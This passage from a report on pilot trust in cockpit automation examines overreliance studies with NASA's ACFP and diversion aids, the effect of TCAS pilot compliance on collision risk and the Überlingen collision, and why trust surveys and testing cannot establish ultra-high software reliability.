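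In half the scenarios, the pilots knew that a passenger was ill, a windshield had shattered or cabin pressure had failed. The planner did not have this information, and its top recommendation was not the best one. The researchers compared each pilot's ranking with the planner's and with a ranking pooled from all the pilots. A correlation of 1 means identical rankings, and 0 means no relationship.

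| Comparison | Control | Value | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the planner, when it had the relevant facts | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| With the planner, when it lacked a relevant fact | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| With the pooled pilots' ranking, when the planner lacked a relevant fact | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.48 |

Ideally, an explanation would raise agreement in the first row and leave it low in the second. The percentage alone came close to this. Adding reasons did not raise agreement further when the planner was well informed, but more than doubled it when the planner was not. Ho and colleagues suggest that the explanations may have been too convincing and caused overtrust.

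That result suggests a possible risk but doesn't establish it, because none of the differences between levels of explanation in the table was statistically significant. Each figure is based on an average of only 12 rankings, and different scenarios may explain some of the variation. The pooled ranking is also a weak standard for correct answers because it came from the same pilots.

The test was fairly easy in one respect, because pilots were told in the training material that the planner had no information about passengers' condition or airport facilities. They therefore knew where to be careful. A fault they hadn't been told about, such as an old weather report, would have been harder to spot.

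### The Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner

Starting in 2013, NASA adapted the planner for use on the ground and renamed it the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP). The slides *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, by Brandt, Russell and colleagues, describe how the ACFP extended the original planner's use from serious emergencies to bad weather, ill passengers and less critical failures. The ACFP was part of a NASA project on flying airliners with fewer pilots, in which an operator at a ground station would help several aircraft at once.

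Sadler, Battiste and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*, tested it with 12 airline pilots at a realistic simulated ground station. In each of six scenarios, a pilot had to find landing sites for six aircraft under time pressure, for a total of 36 decisions per pilot. They again used three levels of explanation. The Baseline level named the recommended airport and runway, with the runway's length, the type of approach and the distance. The Value level added a statement such as a 55 percent chance of completing the approach and landing at the first attempt. The other 45 percent was the chance of having to go around and try again, not of crashing. The Logic level added reasons for each phase of the flight.

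The best option had an 80 to 100 percent chance of success for half the aircraft (low risk) and a 40 to 65 percent chance for the rest (high risk). The researchers recorded whether pilots checked the weather or approach chart behind a recommendation, whether they looked at other airports, and whether they accepted the recommendation.

| What pilots did | Risk | Baseline | Value and Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
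| Checked the data behind the recommendation | Low | 62–65% | 28–34% |
| Checked the data behind the recommendation | High | 62–65% | 41–44% |
| Looked at other options | Low | 74% | 37–38% |
| Looked at other options | High | 73% | 76–78% |

Explanations significantly reduced pilots' checking overall. They also halved the search for alternatives when risk was low, but had no effect on it when risk was high. Pilots apparently believed the ACFP's estimate of high risk but were not convinced that it had found the best option.

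Pilots accepted 79 to 95 percent of recommendations for low-risk aircraft and 73 to 86 percent for high-risk ones, depending on the level of explanation. The paper's abstract reports that agreement increased with transparency, but this effect was not statistically significant. Only the difference between low and high risk was significant.

*Shaping Trust Through Transparent Design* (Lyons, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports the trust ratings from the same experiment, though it gives the number of pilots as 13. The level of explanation had a significant effect on trust, which was highest with Logic and lowest with Baseline. But the reasons that Logic added to Value barely changed how pilots behaved.

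Pilots also tended to trust the Baseline version less if they had already used a version with explanations. A trust score therefore depends partly on which systems the user has already tried, so a certifier could not safely compare scores from trials that presented systems in different orders.

### Better judgement or more acceptance?

The ACFP experiment cannot show whether explanations helped pilots reject bad advice, because it included no deliberately wrong recommendations. The ACFP always recommended the best available runway according to its own risk calculation, so there were no known errors from which to calculate an overreliance rate. Rejections are also hard to judge, since a pilot might have had a good reason that the calculation left out.

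Less checking is an improvement if the displayed percentage is right, because it leaves more time for aircraft in greater danger, but it is dangerous if the percentage is wrong. Suppose an old weather report makes an unsafe runway look 90 percent safe, and checking would reveal the mistake four times in five. Pilots would catch about half of these errors if they checked 63 percent of such recommendations, but only about a quarter if they checked 31 percent. They might check more often when something looks odd, but only a trial with planted errors could establish that.

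Later changes to the ACFP were meant to improve its advice as well as its explanations. The NASA slides report that pilots found its numerical output misleading, so the designers replaced it with descriptions in words. The designers also showed how much weight each factor had and let operators change the weights. In a medical emergency, for example, the ACFP gave extra weight to medical facilities. It could recommend Cheyenne, which had a trauma centre three miles from the airport, over Denver, which was closer to the aircraft but further from such care. The 2014 version had lacked this kind of information.

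Brandt, Lachter and colleagues (2017) compared ground stations with and without these features in a study of four dispatchers and two pilots. With the features, participants were significantly more confident in their own diversion choices (7.8 against 6.3 on a nine-point scale), but hardly more willing to rely on the ACFP without hesitation (5.7 against 5.2). The ratings do not measure whether the choices were better, and greater confidence without better choices would not improve safety.

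### Trials with incomplete advice

In *Make automation G.R.E.A.T (again)*, French researchers Donnot, Hauret and colleagues tried to judge reliance from behaviour. They asked four fighter pilots to fly a bombing mission in a Mirage 2000 simulator with PathOptim, a program that plans routes around air defences. It offered a safe route, a fast route and a compromise. When new missile sites appeared during the flight, the pilot had to update the plan, choose a route and follow it. The researchers also added soldiers with rocket launchers and told the pilots that PathOptim could not account for them.

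The researchers coded each event as follows:

- trust, if the pilot used PathOptim when it could help
- undertrust, if the pilot failed to update it or ignored the new routes when it could help
- overtrust, if the pilot kept to an old route when an update was necessary, or consulted PathOptim about the soldiers

This "trust" category describes appropriate reliance, which made up 33 to 82 percent of events, depending on the pilot, and tended to be higher for pilots who used the program more. Each pilot produced only six to 13 events, so a single decision could change the percentage by 8 to 17 points. All four pilots bombed the target and survived, so mission success did not distinguish good reliance from bad. The method is more useful than the percentages because examiners can use it to decide what counts as overtrust before they watch a flight.

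Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) ran a stronger test in *Beyond Recommendations*. They had 32 professional pilots use a diversion aid in an Airbus A320 simulation, with eight pilots assigned to each of four versions. One recommended airports, one only highlighted possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, one did both, and one displayed information without AI support.

In one scenario, Hamburg airport closed and the aid recommended Hanover. This looked sensible, but the aid did not account for the many other flights that would also divert to Hanover and fill it. The researchers had told pilots that the aid used only the factors on its display. They counted a pilot as overreliant for choosing Hanover without thinking about traffic.

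| Version of the aid | Overreliant pilots |
|---|---|
| No AI support | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Highlights only | 4 of 8 |
| Highlights and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no AI support was statistically significant. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. The estimated increase was sixfold, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.9 to 39. This scenario was not urgent, so haste does not explain the result.

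When the aid's advice was good, it had little room to improve decisions. After an engine failure near Geneva, all eight pilots with recommendations chose the recommended airport, Paris Charles de Gaulle, but so did seven of the eight without AI support. Recommendations saved an average of 85 seconds in that scenario, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Adding continuous highlights increased the saving to 119 seconds, which was significant.

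Zhang and colleagues measured decisions and time but did not use a trust scale, so they could not test whether pilots with higher trust were more likely to choose Hanover. Their results still address the practical question better than the ACFP trial's do. With recommendations, pilots accepted good advice slightly more often and bad advice much more often. The highlights could also mislead. They marked slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots found the colour hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

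Other recent work has focused on usability and explanation. In Ternus (2024), 18 pilots tested an aid that suggests alternate airports in an A320 simulator and were willing to use it. *Optimizing Decision Making in Aviation* (2024) asked six pilots to compare three kinds of help with rerouting, using questionnaires on trust and usability. Neither willingness to use an aid nor a good usability rating is evidence that a pilot will notice a bad route.

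*Explainable AI for Emergency Landing Decisions* instead trains AI models to reproduce pilots' choices of emergency airport. The researchers surveyed professional pilots and expanded the data to 7,140 scenarios for training. Pilots may find such a model easy to trust because it agrees with them. But the crews who crashed at Colorado Springs shared a preference for long runways, and a model that learned the same preference would give the same bad advice.

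A medical trial had a better design for testing judgement. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) used simulated AI advice on blood transfusion and neurosurgery, and gave each participant nine correct recommendations and three incorrect ones. The researchers wanted enough errors to detect overreliance, but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system. They also placed the errors in borderline cases to make them realistic. An aviation trial could use this design and take trust ratings before and after. But with three errors per person, an individual's overreliance rate can only be 0, 33, 67 or 100 percent, so a precise estimate would require many pilots.

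### Advising and taking control

A flight-planning aid can affect safety only through someone's decision. A pilot may reject its recommendation of an unsafe runway, but may also reject a safe one and choose Colorado Springs instead. Auto-GCAS mainly needs the pilot to leave it switched on beforehand. Once it starts a recovery, a pilot who does nothing gets the full benefit if the activation is correct and the full harm if it is mistaken.

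The two kinds of system therefore need different evidence. For an aid, a certifier would want to know how often pilots accept good and bad recommendations under realistic time pressure. For a system that takes control, it matters more how often the system acts correctly, how often it acts when it should not, and how often pilots switch it off. Lyons and colleagues cite a meta-analysis which found that, after a failure, performance suffered most when automation carried out actions itself. That makes the technical evidence more important for these systems, because the operator may struggle to recover.

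An aid may also be easier to bring into use. Meuleau and colleagues doubted that anyone could verify that the Emergency Landing Planner would always give the best recommendation, and noted that certifying cockpit equipment was slow and expensive. They suggested putting much of the planner on a handheld device, or running it on the ground and sending its advice to the cockpit, and believed that neither would require certification. The case for lighter scrutiny depends on pilots catching the aid's mistakes, but in the ACFP trial, pilots who saw a high chance of success checked the data behind only about a third of the recommendations.

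## How does pilots' trust enter the safety calculation for collision avoidance?

An airliner's collision-avoidance system falls between a flight-planning aid and Auto-GCAS. It works out an escape manoeuvre by itself, but on most aircraft the manoeuvre must be flown by a pilot, who has a few seconds to begin and no time to check the system's reasoning. Safety engineers already calculate how much these systems reduce the risk of collision. Pilots' behaviour is an input to that calculation, so engineers can estimate how much the risk rises when fewer pilots follow the system's instructions.

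### How the system detects a threat

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is a last resort for cases where air traffic control and the pilots' own lookout have both failed. The US Congress made it compulsory on many aircraft after an airliner and a light aircraft collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986. EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), from the organisation that coordinates European air traffic, explains how it works:

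1. TCAS interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radios that report altitude, and tracks how far away each aircraft is and how fast it is approaching.
2. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time to closest approach. It also checks whether the two aircraft are, or soon will be, at similar altitudes.
3. Typically 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach, it issues a traffic advisory ("Traffic, traffic"), so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft and get ready.
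4. If the threat remains, it issues a resolution advisory, typically 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. This is an instruction to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed, which includes levelling off.
5. If both aircraft have TCAS and both need an advisory, the two units coordinate over a data link so that, for example, one climbs and the other descends.

TCAS bases its advisories on how soon two aircraft could collide, because distance alone is a poor measure of danger. With a threshold of 35 seconds, two airliners closing at 900 knots would trigger an advisory when they were almost nine nautical miles apart, while two aircraft closing at 180 knots would trigger one at less than two nautical miles.

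TCAS has no data on what the autopilot is about to do. If an aircraft is climbing fast towards a level 1,000 feet below another aircraft, TCAS projects that the climb will continue and may issue an advisory, even though the autopilot was going to level off in time. Pilots often regard these advisories as a nuisance.

A newer family of systems, ACAS X, uses dynamic programming, a mathematical method for finding the best sequence of decisions. The version for airliners, ACAS Xa, also makes more use of the positions that aircraft broadcast. European authorities approved it in March 2025. It issues much the same instructions as TCAS, and pilots still have to follow them.

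### The pilot that the studies assume

The standard pilot in the safety studies starts to respond within 5 seconds of the first advisory and accelerates the aircraft vertically at a quarter of a g. If TCAS later reverses or strengthens the advisory, the pilot has 2.5 seconds to respond and must accelerate at a third of a g. Assumptions about pilots' reactions also mattered in the approval of the Boeing 737 MAX.

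Suppose an aircraft in level flight receives a climb advisory 25 seconds before closest approach. The advisory requires a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The standard pilot waits 5 seconds, takes about 3 more to reach that rate, and has climbed about 460 feet by closest approach. Each extra second of delay reduces the climb by 25 feet, so a pilot who starts after 15 seconds climbs only about 210 feet. A near mid-air collision means passing within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally, so the extra 10 seconds could remove most of the margin.

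### From compliance to risk

The usual measure of benefit is the risk ratio, the chance of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the chance without it. A European study calculated a ratio of 4.9 percent for TCAS and 3.7 to 4.2 percent for ACAS Xa. EUROCONTROL stresses that the TCAS figure is theoretical. It comes from models of encounters and covers only the decision logic, not, for example, errors in tracking other aircraft.

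Those figures apply when pilots follow their advisories. Let *c* be the share of advisories that pilots follow, *F* the risk ratio when they do, and *N* the ratio when they do not. Every encounter belongs to one group or the other, so the overall ratio is the weighted average:

overall risk ratio = *c* × *F* + (1 − *c*) × *N*

Suppose *F* is 0.05 and *N* is 1, so that an advisory that is not followed gives no protection. At 90 percent compliance, the overall ratio is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.145. At 60 percent, it is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 1, or 0.43. The remaining risk is about three times as high at 60 percent compliance, even though the equipment is identical.

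Better software can do little about this. At 60 percent compliance, improving *F* from 0.05 to 0.04 lowers the overall ratio only from 0.43 to 0.424. Raising compliance by less than one percentage point would have the same effect. Even perfect software would leave a ratio of 0.40. EUROCONTROL likewise calls pilots' response the most important single factor in the performance of TCAS.

A pilot who manoeuvres the wrong way can turn a safe encounter into a dangerous one, so this behaviour needs its own term. If *w* is the share of wrong-way responses and *W* is their risk ratio, then:

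overall risk ratio = *c* × *F* + (1 − *c* − *w*) × *N* + *w* × *W*

*W* can be greater than 1. If we give it an invented value of 3, and 60 percent of pilots comply while 5 percent go the wrong way, the total is 0.03 + 0.35 + 0.15, or 0.53. The pilots who go the wrong way raise the total by almost a quarter, from 0.43 to 0.53.

In practice, the formula's *N* is not always 1 and can be lower, because the other aircraft may escape by following its own advisory. But a pilot who ignores a coordinated advisory also restricts what the other aircraft's system can do, and EUROCONTROL warns that this may leave the other crew worse off than if the first aircraft had carried no TCAS.

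The other simplification concerns *c*, which should be the share of advisories that pilots obey in encounters that would otherwise end in a near collision. An average over all advisories is right only if pilots are equally likely to obey in dangerous and harmless encounters. If they mostly ignore advisories in harmless encounters, the average makes the system look worse than it is.

### What radar recordings show

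The best European evidence is *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), a EUROCONTROL study based on a year of radar recordings from western and central Europe, covering more than nine million flight hours. Aircraft transmit their advisories to the ground, so the researchers could compare each one with what the aircraft then did. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds, but could not assess the 144 that only told pilots to avoid certain vertical speeds.

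The study used two methods to judge whether pilots complied with collision avoidance advisories. Method A followed an industry standard, IATA's *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories*, and compared the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds with the vertical speed the advisory required. Method B also took into account what the aircraft had been doing before the advisory. It allowed the pilot 5 seconds to react, followed by a vertical acceleration of a quarter of a g, which is the same response that the safety studies assume.

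| Response after 8 seconds | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak, or no response | 24% | 40% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The gap between 34 and 1 percent comes mostly from how the two methods define an opposite response. If an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute when it receives an instruction to climb, a pilot who responds exactly as the standard requires will still be descending at about 550 feet per minute 8 seconds later. Method A can count this as an opposite response because the aircraft is going down. Method B counts it as following the instruction, and counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed vertical speed in the wrong direction.

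The calculated risk depends heavily on the choice of method. If excessive responses protect as well as correct ones, weak ones do not protect at all, and *W* is again 3, the overall ratio is about 0.46 with Method B's figures and about 1.27 with Method A's. A ratio of 1.27 would mean that TCAS makes flying more dangerous. That is not believable, since many of the responses Method A counted as opposite were only late. After 16 seconds, the share it counted as opposite had fallen to 11 percent. Method B is the better input because it defines compliance the same way as the simulations that produced *F*.

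Nevertheless, many pilots were shown Method A's numbers. IFATCA's *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, a joint appeal from the international federations of controllers and pilots, reported that pilots followed only 38 percent of advisories correctly and manoeuvred the opposite way in 34 percent of cases. Its call for more training was reasonable, but the 34 percent figure greatly overstates how often pilots chose the wrong direction.

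Even Method B leaves a serious problem, because pilots followed about 65 percent of the instructions to level off but only about 31 percent of those to climb or descend. Instructions to climb or descend probably matter more, since many aircraft told to level off were about to do so anyway. Much of the shortfall comes from weak responses, though a weak climb is better than none. To include weak responses properly, engineers would have to simulate them and calculate a separate risk ratio for them.

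The recordings also give some direct evidence about safety. In close encounters, judged by Method A, four aircraft that followed a descend advisory passed an average of 407 feet vertically from the other aircraft. The average was 295 feet for twelve that responded too weakly and 60 feet for two that went the opposite way. Vertical separation was greater when pilots followed the advisory, as one would expect, but the samples are tiny. For one kind of level-off advisory the order was reversed, mainly because the late responders were already going to level off safely.

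A simulator study also shows how much the definition of compliance matters. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found that pilots complied for 96.6 percent of an advisory's duration on average, but complied fully in only 68 percent of runs. A safety case would look far better with the first number as *c* than with the second.

### Why pilots do something else

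Michalski and Drozdowski did not study why pilots failed to comply, and radar cannot show what a pilot was thinking. According to EUROCONTROL, pilots ignore a collision avoidance instruction or do the opposite mainly because they misread the display or mishear the spoken instruction, give priority to a controller, or manoeuvre based on what they see or judge.

Some wrong responses to collision avoidance instructions have little to do with trust. A pilot who misunderstands an instruction may trust the system completely. Version 7.0 of TCAS included the instruction "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", which did not give a direction. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2014), some pilots unintentionally responded to it the wrong way. The next version replaced the instruction with "Level off, level off". A trust questionnaire would not have found this fault, because the pilots were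 trying to obey.

Pilots who rely on their own eyes are making a judgement closer to trust, because they believe that they can see the other aircraft and that it will pass safely. American rules give pilots some discretion to decline an advisory when they have definitely identified the other aircraft. International rules require pilots to respond even in clear weather, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Pilots who rely on sight may be looking at the wrong aircraft, or the one they see may be about to follow an advisory of its own.

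Michalski and Drozdowski found poor compliance with advisories at high altitude as well as low, and they suggest that some pilots delay a level-off until they reach the level the controller assigned. Many people in aviation assume that pilots ignore advisories mainly at low altitude, where they can more easily see other traffic, but seeing traffic cannot be the whole explanation.

The safest policy is for pilots to obey every TCAS advisory, even if they have little trust in any single one. Experience gives them some reason to doubt the system. In more than two-thirds of European advisories, the aircraft had not yet breached the controllers' separation limits when TCAS issued the instruction, so a pilot could correctly believe that most advisories are unnecessary. But even if only one advisory in 100 prevented a collision, obeying would be worthwhile as long as an unneeded manoeuvre did less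 than a hundredth of the harm of a collision.

Pilots also did not fully trust ground-proximity warnings at first, according to *The Technology Continuum on the Commercial Flight Deck* (Miller, Holley and colleagues, 2025). The United States required the warnings on airliners in 1974, but the early equipment measured only the height above the ground directly below and could not detect a mountain ahead. The paper reports that an enhanced version in the 1990s removed this limitation. The better equipment justified more trust.

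Miller and colleagues also cite a 2006 report that no passenger in the United States had died since 1974 in a crash where a large airliner flew into the ground under control. If so, the warnings may have saved many lives while pilots still doubted them. But other changes in those decades, including altitude warnings for air traffic controllers, probably helped too.

### What Überlingen changed

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying passengers and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were on course to collide near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the aircraft's collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed them to climb, while the 757's TCAS instructed its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew continued to follow the controller, and the 757's crew followed TCAS. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on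 board.

The Tupolev crew's choice is poor evidence that they distrusted TCAS. They had already begun to follow the controller's instruction, and the rules and manuals of the time did not make it clear enough whether TCAS or the controller took priority. EUROCONTROL (2002) described a similar conflict in a bulletin from the same month. A controller who was busy with another problem told a Boeing 737 to descend, shortly before TCAS instructed the ATR 72 coming towards it to descend as well.

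International rules now state plainly that a pilot must follow the advisory even if it contradicts the controller, and must never manoeuvre against it. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. Engineers also corrected weaknesses in how version 7.0 reversed its advisories, so version 7.1 works better when one aircraft does not move as the system predicts. The rules were meant to raise *c* and lower *w* in the formula, while the new software reduced the harm when pilots still did the wrong thing.

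### Depending less on the pilot

Pilots may comply more often if they receive fewer unneeded advisories. In simulations of 12 million European flight hours, ACAS Xa issued 638 advisories and TCAS issued 1,624, a reduction of about 60 percent. Airbus's TCAS Alert Prevention function also reduces unneeded advisories. After a traffic advisory, it slows the climb or descent near the assigned level, which makes TCAS less likely to predict a collision.

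These reductions would make pilots' trust more justified, but the simulations do not show whether pilots will obey the remaining advisories more often. Average compliance could fall even if pilots respond to each type of advisory as before. Suppose that 75 of 100 advisories are level-offs, which pilots follow 65 percent of the time, and 25 are climbs or descents, which they follow 32 percent of the time. If new software removes 50 of the level-offs, average compliance drops from about 57 percent to about 49 percent. Analysts should therefore compare compliance for each type of advisory separately.

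Fewer alerts can also have drawbacks. ACAS Xa issued an advisory in 85 percent of very close encounters, compared with 97 percent for TCAS. EUROCONTROL says that the aircraft converged very slowly in all the missing cases, and that simulations showed no harm to safety. In encounters with aircraft that had no collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa failed to give at least five seconds' notice with a traffic advisory in 104 cases, compared with 71 for TCAS. That matters if pilots need the notice to respond on time.

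Designers can also make the system more tolerant of pilots who do not follow its advisories. ACAS Xa gives about 47 percent more safety benefit than TCAS when one pilot does not follow an advisory, and 16 to 24 percent more when pilots do. Most of its advantage in the formula may therefore come from a lower *N*.

The most direct solution is to let the autopilot fly the advisory. Airbus has fitted this function to all A350s and A380s and to new A320-family aircraft since 2017. By September 2021, 31 percent of the A320 family operated with it. If the autopilot is on when the advisory comes, the pilot can leave it on and check that the aircraft reaches the right vertical speed. The autopilot may start the maneuver gently after 3 seconds or more firmly after 5. In the earlier climb example, starting after 3 seconds at 0.15 g gains about 485 feet, slightly more than the standard pilot.

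As of April 2025, this function was not available with ACAS Xa, so an airline might have to choose between better logic and more dependable responses. If the autopilot raises compliance with TCAS to 95 percent, and *F* is 0.05 and *N* is 1, the overall ratio is about 0.10. For ACAS Xa at 60 percent compliance, with *F* at 0.04 and *N* still at 1, the ratio is 0.42. Even if ACAS Xa's better handling of disobedience cut *N* to 0.53, the ratio would be about 0.24. TCAS would be safer in this example, though flight data would have to confirm the assumed 95 percent compliance.

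Pritchett and Fleming found that automatic responses increased full compliance in their simulator but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance during crossing climbs, in which one aircraft has to climb through the other's altitude. Training improved compliance, while changes to the traffic display made no significant difference.

### Systems that pilots can switch off

The same arithmetic applies to a system that acts by itself, such as Auto-GCAS. Let *a* be the share of the risk that the pilot meets while it is on, and *F* the risk ratio when it acts, which includes any collisions that it causes, for example by steering into an aircraft it has not detected. The formula becomes:

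overall risk ratio = *a* × *F* + (1 − *a*) × 1

TCAS use suggests how often pilots fly without such protection. In two weeks of airline flights, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 0.6 percent of flights spent time in a mode that gives traffic advisories but no instructions, and 1.4 percent had TCAS out of service, switched off or not installed. If TCAS flew all its own advisories and those flights carried 2 percent of the risk, the overall ratio would be 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02, or about 0.07, far below the 0.43 for pilots who obey 60 percent of the time.

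That result depends on pilots not switching the system off when they need it most. If it is off for 2 percent of flying hours but those hours are ten times as dangerous as the rest, they account for about 17 percent of the risk. The overall ratio then rises to about 0.21. A certifier therefore has to know both how often and when pilots switch a system off.

Distrust is only one reason for a system to be off. Michalski and Drozdowski believe that on most flights in the limited mode, crews had selected it by mistake. TCAS also stops issuing resolution advisories during a ground-proximity warning and for 10 seconds afterwards, because avoiding the ground takes priority. False satellite-navigation signals can set off these warnings high above any terrain, leaving an aircraft without resolution advisories whether or not its pilots trust them.

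### What a trust score could add

None of these formulas contains a term for trust. They require the share of advisories that pilots follow, the share they oppose, the delay and strength of their responses, and the share of the risk that pilots encounter with the system off. Radar and flight recorders can supply most of these data, so the safety case should include pilots' behaviour as a measured input and state its definition and uncertainty.

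A survey by Miller and colleagues shows why a trust score cannot replace *c*. Of 220 pilots, 52 percent said they trusted AI to assist with pilot tasks, and 73 percent believed it could make accurate and timely decisions. These are useful measures of opinion, but neither is a value of *c*, because the pilots who said they trusted AI might obey every advisory or hardly any.

A trust score could still help where behaviour is hard to observe. Short-haul airliners receive about one resolution advisory in 3,000 flights, so a pilot who flies 500 times a year would receive one about every six years. That is too few to measure the pilot's compliance from service records, and a new system has no records. If simulator trials showed that pilots with lower scores responded later or less often, an airline could use the score to decide whom to retrain, and a certifier could use it as an early sign that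 compliance might fall. The score would have to predict responses better than pilots' training, experience and type of operation already do. In Porter and Fealing's experiment, trust scores did not predict how much people relied on an aid, which is a reason to test this before using a score.

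## What can trust evidence not show about safety?

A trust score could predict pilots' behaviour perfectly without showing whether the system they trust is safe. People base their trust mainly on what they see a system do, so their trust can track safety only where they have seen the failures that matter, and few pilots ever see the worst failures. If a fault causes a crash on one flight in ten million, the other 9,999,999 flights look the same as flights with a sound system, so the pilots on those flights have no reason to trust the system less.

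### How much a report of high trust is worth

An assessor can use Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a belief, to put a value on a pilot's report. Suppose pilots would report high trust in a safe system with probability 0.90, and in a similar system with a rare fatal flaw with probability 0.88. An assessor starts with even odds that the system is safe and then hears one pilot report high trust. The probability that the system is safe is now:

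(0.5 × 0.90) ÷ (0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.88) = 0.506

The report has moved the assessor from 50 percent to 50.6 percent. An assessor who started at 90 percent would move to 90.2 percent.

These figures are invented, and they probably make the trust report look more informative than it would be. Suppose 90 percent of pilots who have never seen the flaw report high trust, and every pilot who has seen it reports low trust. The overall probability of a high-trust report then drops to 0.88 only if about one pilot in 45 has seen the flaw. If the flaw were much rarer, the two probabilities would be almost equal and the report would be almost worthless as evidence.

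Asking more pilots helps less than one might expect. If 128 of the 142 F-16 pilots in the Auto-GCAS survey had reported high trust and the other 14 low trust, these probabilities would raise an assessor's confidence from 50 percent to only 58 percent. Even this small rise assumes that the pilots' reports are independent, but pilots in a squadron fly the same software in the same weather and hear the same stories. Some also trust a system because they respect its engineers. Others trust it because they know an authority has approved it, so the authority would be counting its own finding twice if it treated their trust as new evidence.

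A report of low trust is stronger evidence than a report of high trust. In the same example, a pilot reports low trust with probability 0.10 if the system is safe and 0.12 if it is flawed. One such report lowers the assessor's belief that the system is safe from 50 to 45.5 percent, a change about eight times as large as that from a report of high trust.

### How long a rare failure can stay hidden

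An assessor could count pilots' flying hours instead of relying on their opinions. If a system fails at a constant rate *λ* per hour, its chance of getting through *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*). If it does get through them without failing, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is the value of *λ* that makes this chance 5 percent, which is about 3/*n*.

To show a failure rate below one in a billion per hour, a fleet would need about three billion hours without a failure. If 142 pilots each flew 200 hours a year, they would fly 28,400 hours in total. A year without a failure would show only that the system fails less often than about once in 9,500 hours, a limit some 100,000 times higher than the target. The group would need about 106,000 years without a failure to show that the system meets the target, and the pilots would have to notice every failure. A trust survey of the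 same pilots reduces all those hours to a few ratings, so it is usually even weaker evidence.

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing such software for long enough to measure its reliability is impractical. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years. To distinguish this system from one ten times worse, at conventional statistical error rates, testers would have to wait for the third failure, which would take about 342 years.

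Butler and Finelli also asked whether developers could save time by fixing each bug that appeared and extrapolating the improvement. They used data from an experiment in which one program's chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target and would need about 340,000 years to find the last one. Testing tends to reveal the common bugs first, so the remaining ones are the hardest to find.

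A related weakness is that backup software can fail at the same time as the software it backs up. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. One reason is that some inputs are difficult for every version. A pilot acting as the backup may have trouble in the same conditions as the machine, since a storm that gives a landing planner bad data may also hide the runway from the crew.

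Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian methods. For an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that a system will run for another *t* hours after *t*₀ hours without failure is:

*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

After 28,400 hours without a failure, the observer should see only an even chance of another 28,400. The chance of a billion more is about 0.003 percent. A strong prior opinion that the system is reliable would improve these figures, but the observer would have to justify it, and a developer's good record provides little justification. If a company's method has produced ten successful systems out of ten, the same kind of calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of success. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining a system's operating record with its developer's record gives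 more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

The problem is much smaller for less severe failures. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses a system that warns crews when their aircraft is taxiing towards a "No Entry" sign. A neural network detects the signs in video from a camera on the aircraft. The crew is also looking for them, so the loss of the warning counts as a minor failure, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours. About 3,000 failure-free hours would be enough to claim with 95 percent confidence that the system meets this limit, and the 142 pilots would fly them in less than six weeks. Their experience would then be substantial evidence, as long as they noticed when a warning was missing, because a distracted crew that missed both the sign and the absence of a warning would report that everything had gone well.

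### What later Bayesian work adds

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and thought its basic message still valid. They stressed that they had never set a fixed limit on what testing could show, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence. Faster computers had allowed far more simulated operation, but assessors then had to worry about whether the simulator was realistic and whether the program that checked the results was correct.

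Littlewood and Strigini also wanted assessors to consider the probability that software contains no relevant faults. Careful development and proofs are more naturally evidence of that than of any particular failure rate. This partly avoids the difficulty of demonstrating a very low failure rate, because software with no relevant faults will not fail even in a billion hours of operation.

A recent method combines such a belief with test results. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, let assessors state only the beliefs they can defend, then calculate the worst result consistent with those beliefs. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent confident, on engineering grounds, that a system has no fatal flaw, but has no idea how often a flaw would cause a crash if there were one. Treating each flying hour as a separate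 trial, their formula gives these minimum chances of avoiding a fatal failure:

| Period | Before any flying | After 28,400 hours without failure |
|---|---|---|
| The next 28,400 hours | 90% | 97% |
| The next billion hours | 90% | 90% |

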